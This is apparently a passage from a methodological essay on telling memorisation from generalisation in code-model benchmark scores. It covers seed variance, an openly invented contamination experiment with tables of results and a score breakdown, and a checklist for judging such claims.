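None of these calculations allows for variation between training runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a training seed, which sets the random choices in a run, affects many questions at once. Adding questions therefore doesn't average its effect away. If scores vary between otherwise identical runs with standard deviation $\tau$, and each version of the data gets $R$ runs, the standard error of the difference becomes roughly

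$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2}{N} + \frac{2\tau^2}{R}},$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance across problems of the difference between the two models' results.

For the 190 paired problems above, the first part alone gives a standard error of 3.6 points. If $\tau$ is 2 points and each version is run once, the standard error rises to 4.6 points, and the chance of detecting a 10-point difference falls from 80% to about 59%. Running each version three times raises that chance to at least 72%, and higher if averaging the runs also reduces the noise in individual answers.

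The size of $\tau$ varies so much between set-ups that researchers have to measure it for their own. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only the seed moved scores by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also reports large differences between seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models. But in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model's average score over several tasks varied by only 0.5 points across three seeds. When repeated runs require too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests estimating noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run.

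The invented team trains each version three times, which makes 15 runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk saved compute by fitting ten experiments into one training run. That works for experiments that don't affect one another, such as contamination and watermarking. The team can't combine its versions like this, because duplicating one half may also improve the model's performance on the other.

### Results and verdict

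The table shows the invented results as the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs and ten answers per problem. The standard error of a difference between the gains on the two halves is about 2 percentage points.

| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| Clean | 20 | 20 | 54 |
| Clean plus exact copies of the seen half | 65 | 22 | 53 |
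| Clean plus semantic duplicates of the seen half | 57 | 50 | 55 |
| Clean plus similar but different code | 22 | 22 | 54 |

Semantic duplicates of the seen half raised accuracy on the unseen half by 30 points, though none of them duplicated an unseen problem. The model must have learned something from them that carried over. The drop from 60% to 20% in the first two rows, when the duplicates were removed, therefore doesn't show that two thirds of the score came from memory.

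The team can divide the original 60 points as follows:

| Source | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Training data without duplicates | Clean run | 20 |
| More practice on similar code | 22 − 20 | 2 |
| Duplicates of other problems in the benchmark | 50 − 22 | 28 |
| Duplicates of the same problem | 57 − 50 | 7 |
| Unexplained | 60 − 57 | 3 |

The 28 points could still come from instance-based generalisation if the unseen problems that improved were close to seen ones. The team therefore split the unseen half by similarity to the nearest seen problem. Accuracy rose by 31 points in the closer group and 29 points in the more distant group, so closeness made little difference. The control rose by 1 point, with a 90% confidence interval from −2 to 4, which meets the team's criterion for no change. Most of the 28 points are therefore shallow generalisation.

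The 7 points are the best estimate of what the model gained from stored versions of the same problem. Even this may be too high, because a semantic duplicate can teach a method that only one test problem requires. The 3 unexplained points may come from near-copies, which the team didn't put back, or from semantic duplicates of the other half.

Memory thus accounts for about 7 to 10 of the 60 points, and the memorisation hypothesis is false for this benchmark. However, the score is a poor measure of general programming ability, since about half of it comes from skills that didn't help on the control. The 20 points that remain without duplicates are the best candidates for a learned procedure, although the model could have relied on less similar examples for some of them. The division assumes that the effects add up, so the shares are only approximate if the effects strengthen or weaken one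 another.

### The same study with one number changed

Suppose semantic duplicates of the seen half had raised the score on the unseen half to only 22%, instead of 50%. The model would have gained no more on unseen problems than it did from similar code. We would then attribute the 28 points to duplicates of the same problem, which would account for 35 points in total, or 58% of the score. The memorisation hypothesis would probably be true for this benchmark.

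The clean run would still have scored 20%, so removing the duplicates could not have distinguished the two cases. Before accepting the new conclusion, the team should change the seen problems so that the stored solutions are wrong, then check whether the model still solves them.

### A checklist for other people's claims

These questions apply to a claim that a model "only memorises" or "truly generalises":

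- How much of the score does the claim cover? A few memorised items don't show that a model mainly memorises, and a few new solutions don't show that it never does.
- Did the researchers look for reworded duplicates, or only for matching text?
- Did they compare the same items with and without duplicates in training? If not, did they measure difficulty independently of the model?
- If they removed examples, did they also remove what the model needed to learn the method?
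- If the model solved new problems, could it have adapted the solution to a similar old one?
- Was the control benchmark a test of the same skill, with a score well above chance?
- Were there enough items and training runs to detect an effect of the size in question?
- Does the claim go beyond the models and tests in the study? Djiré and colleagues found strong signs of memorisation in the code model StarCoder on one benchmark, APPS, while most of the models they tested generalised well on basic programming tasks.
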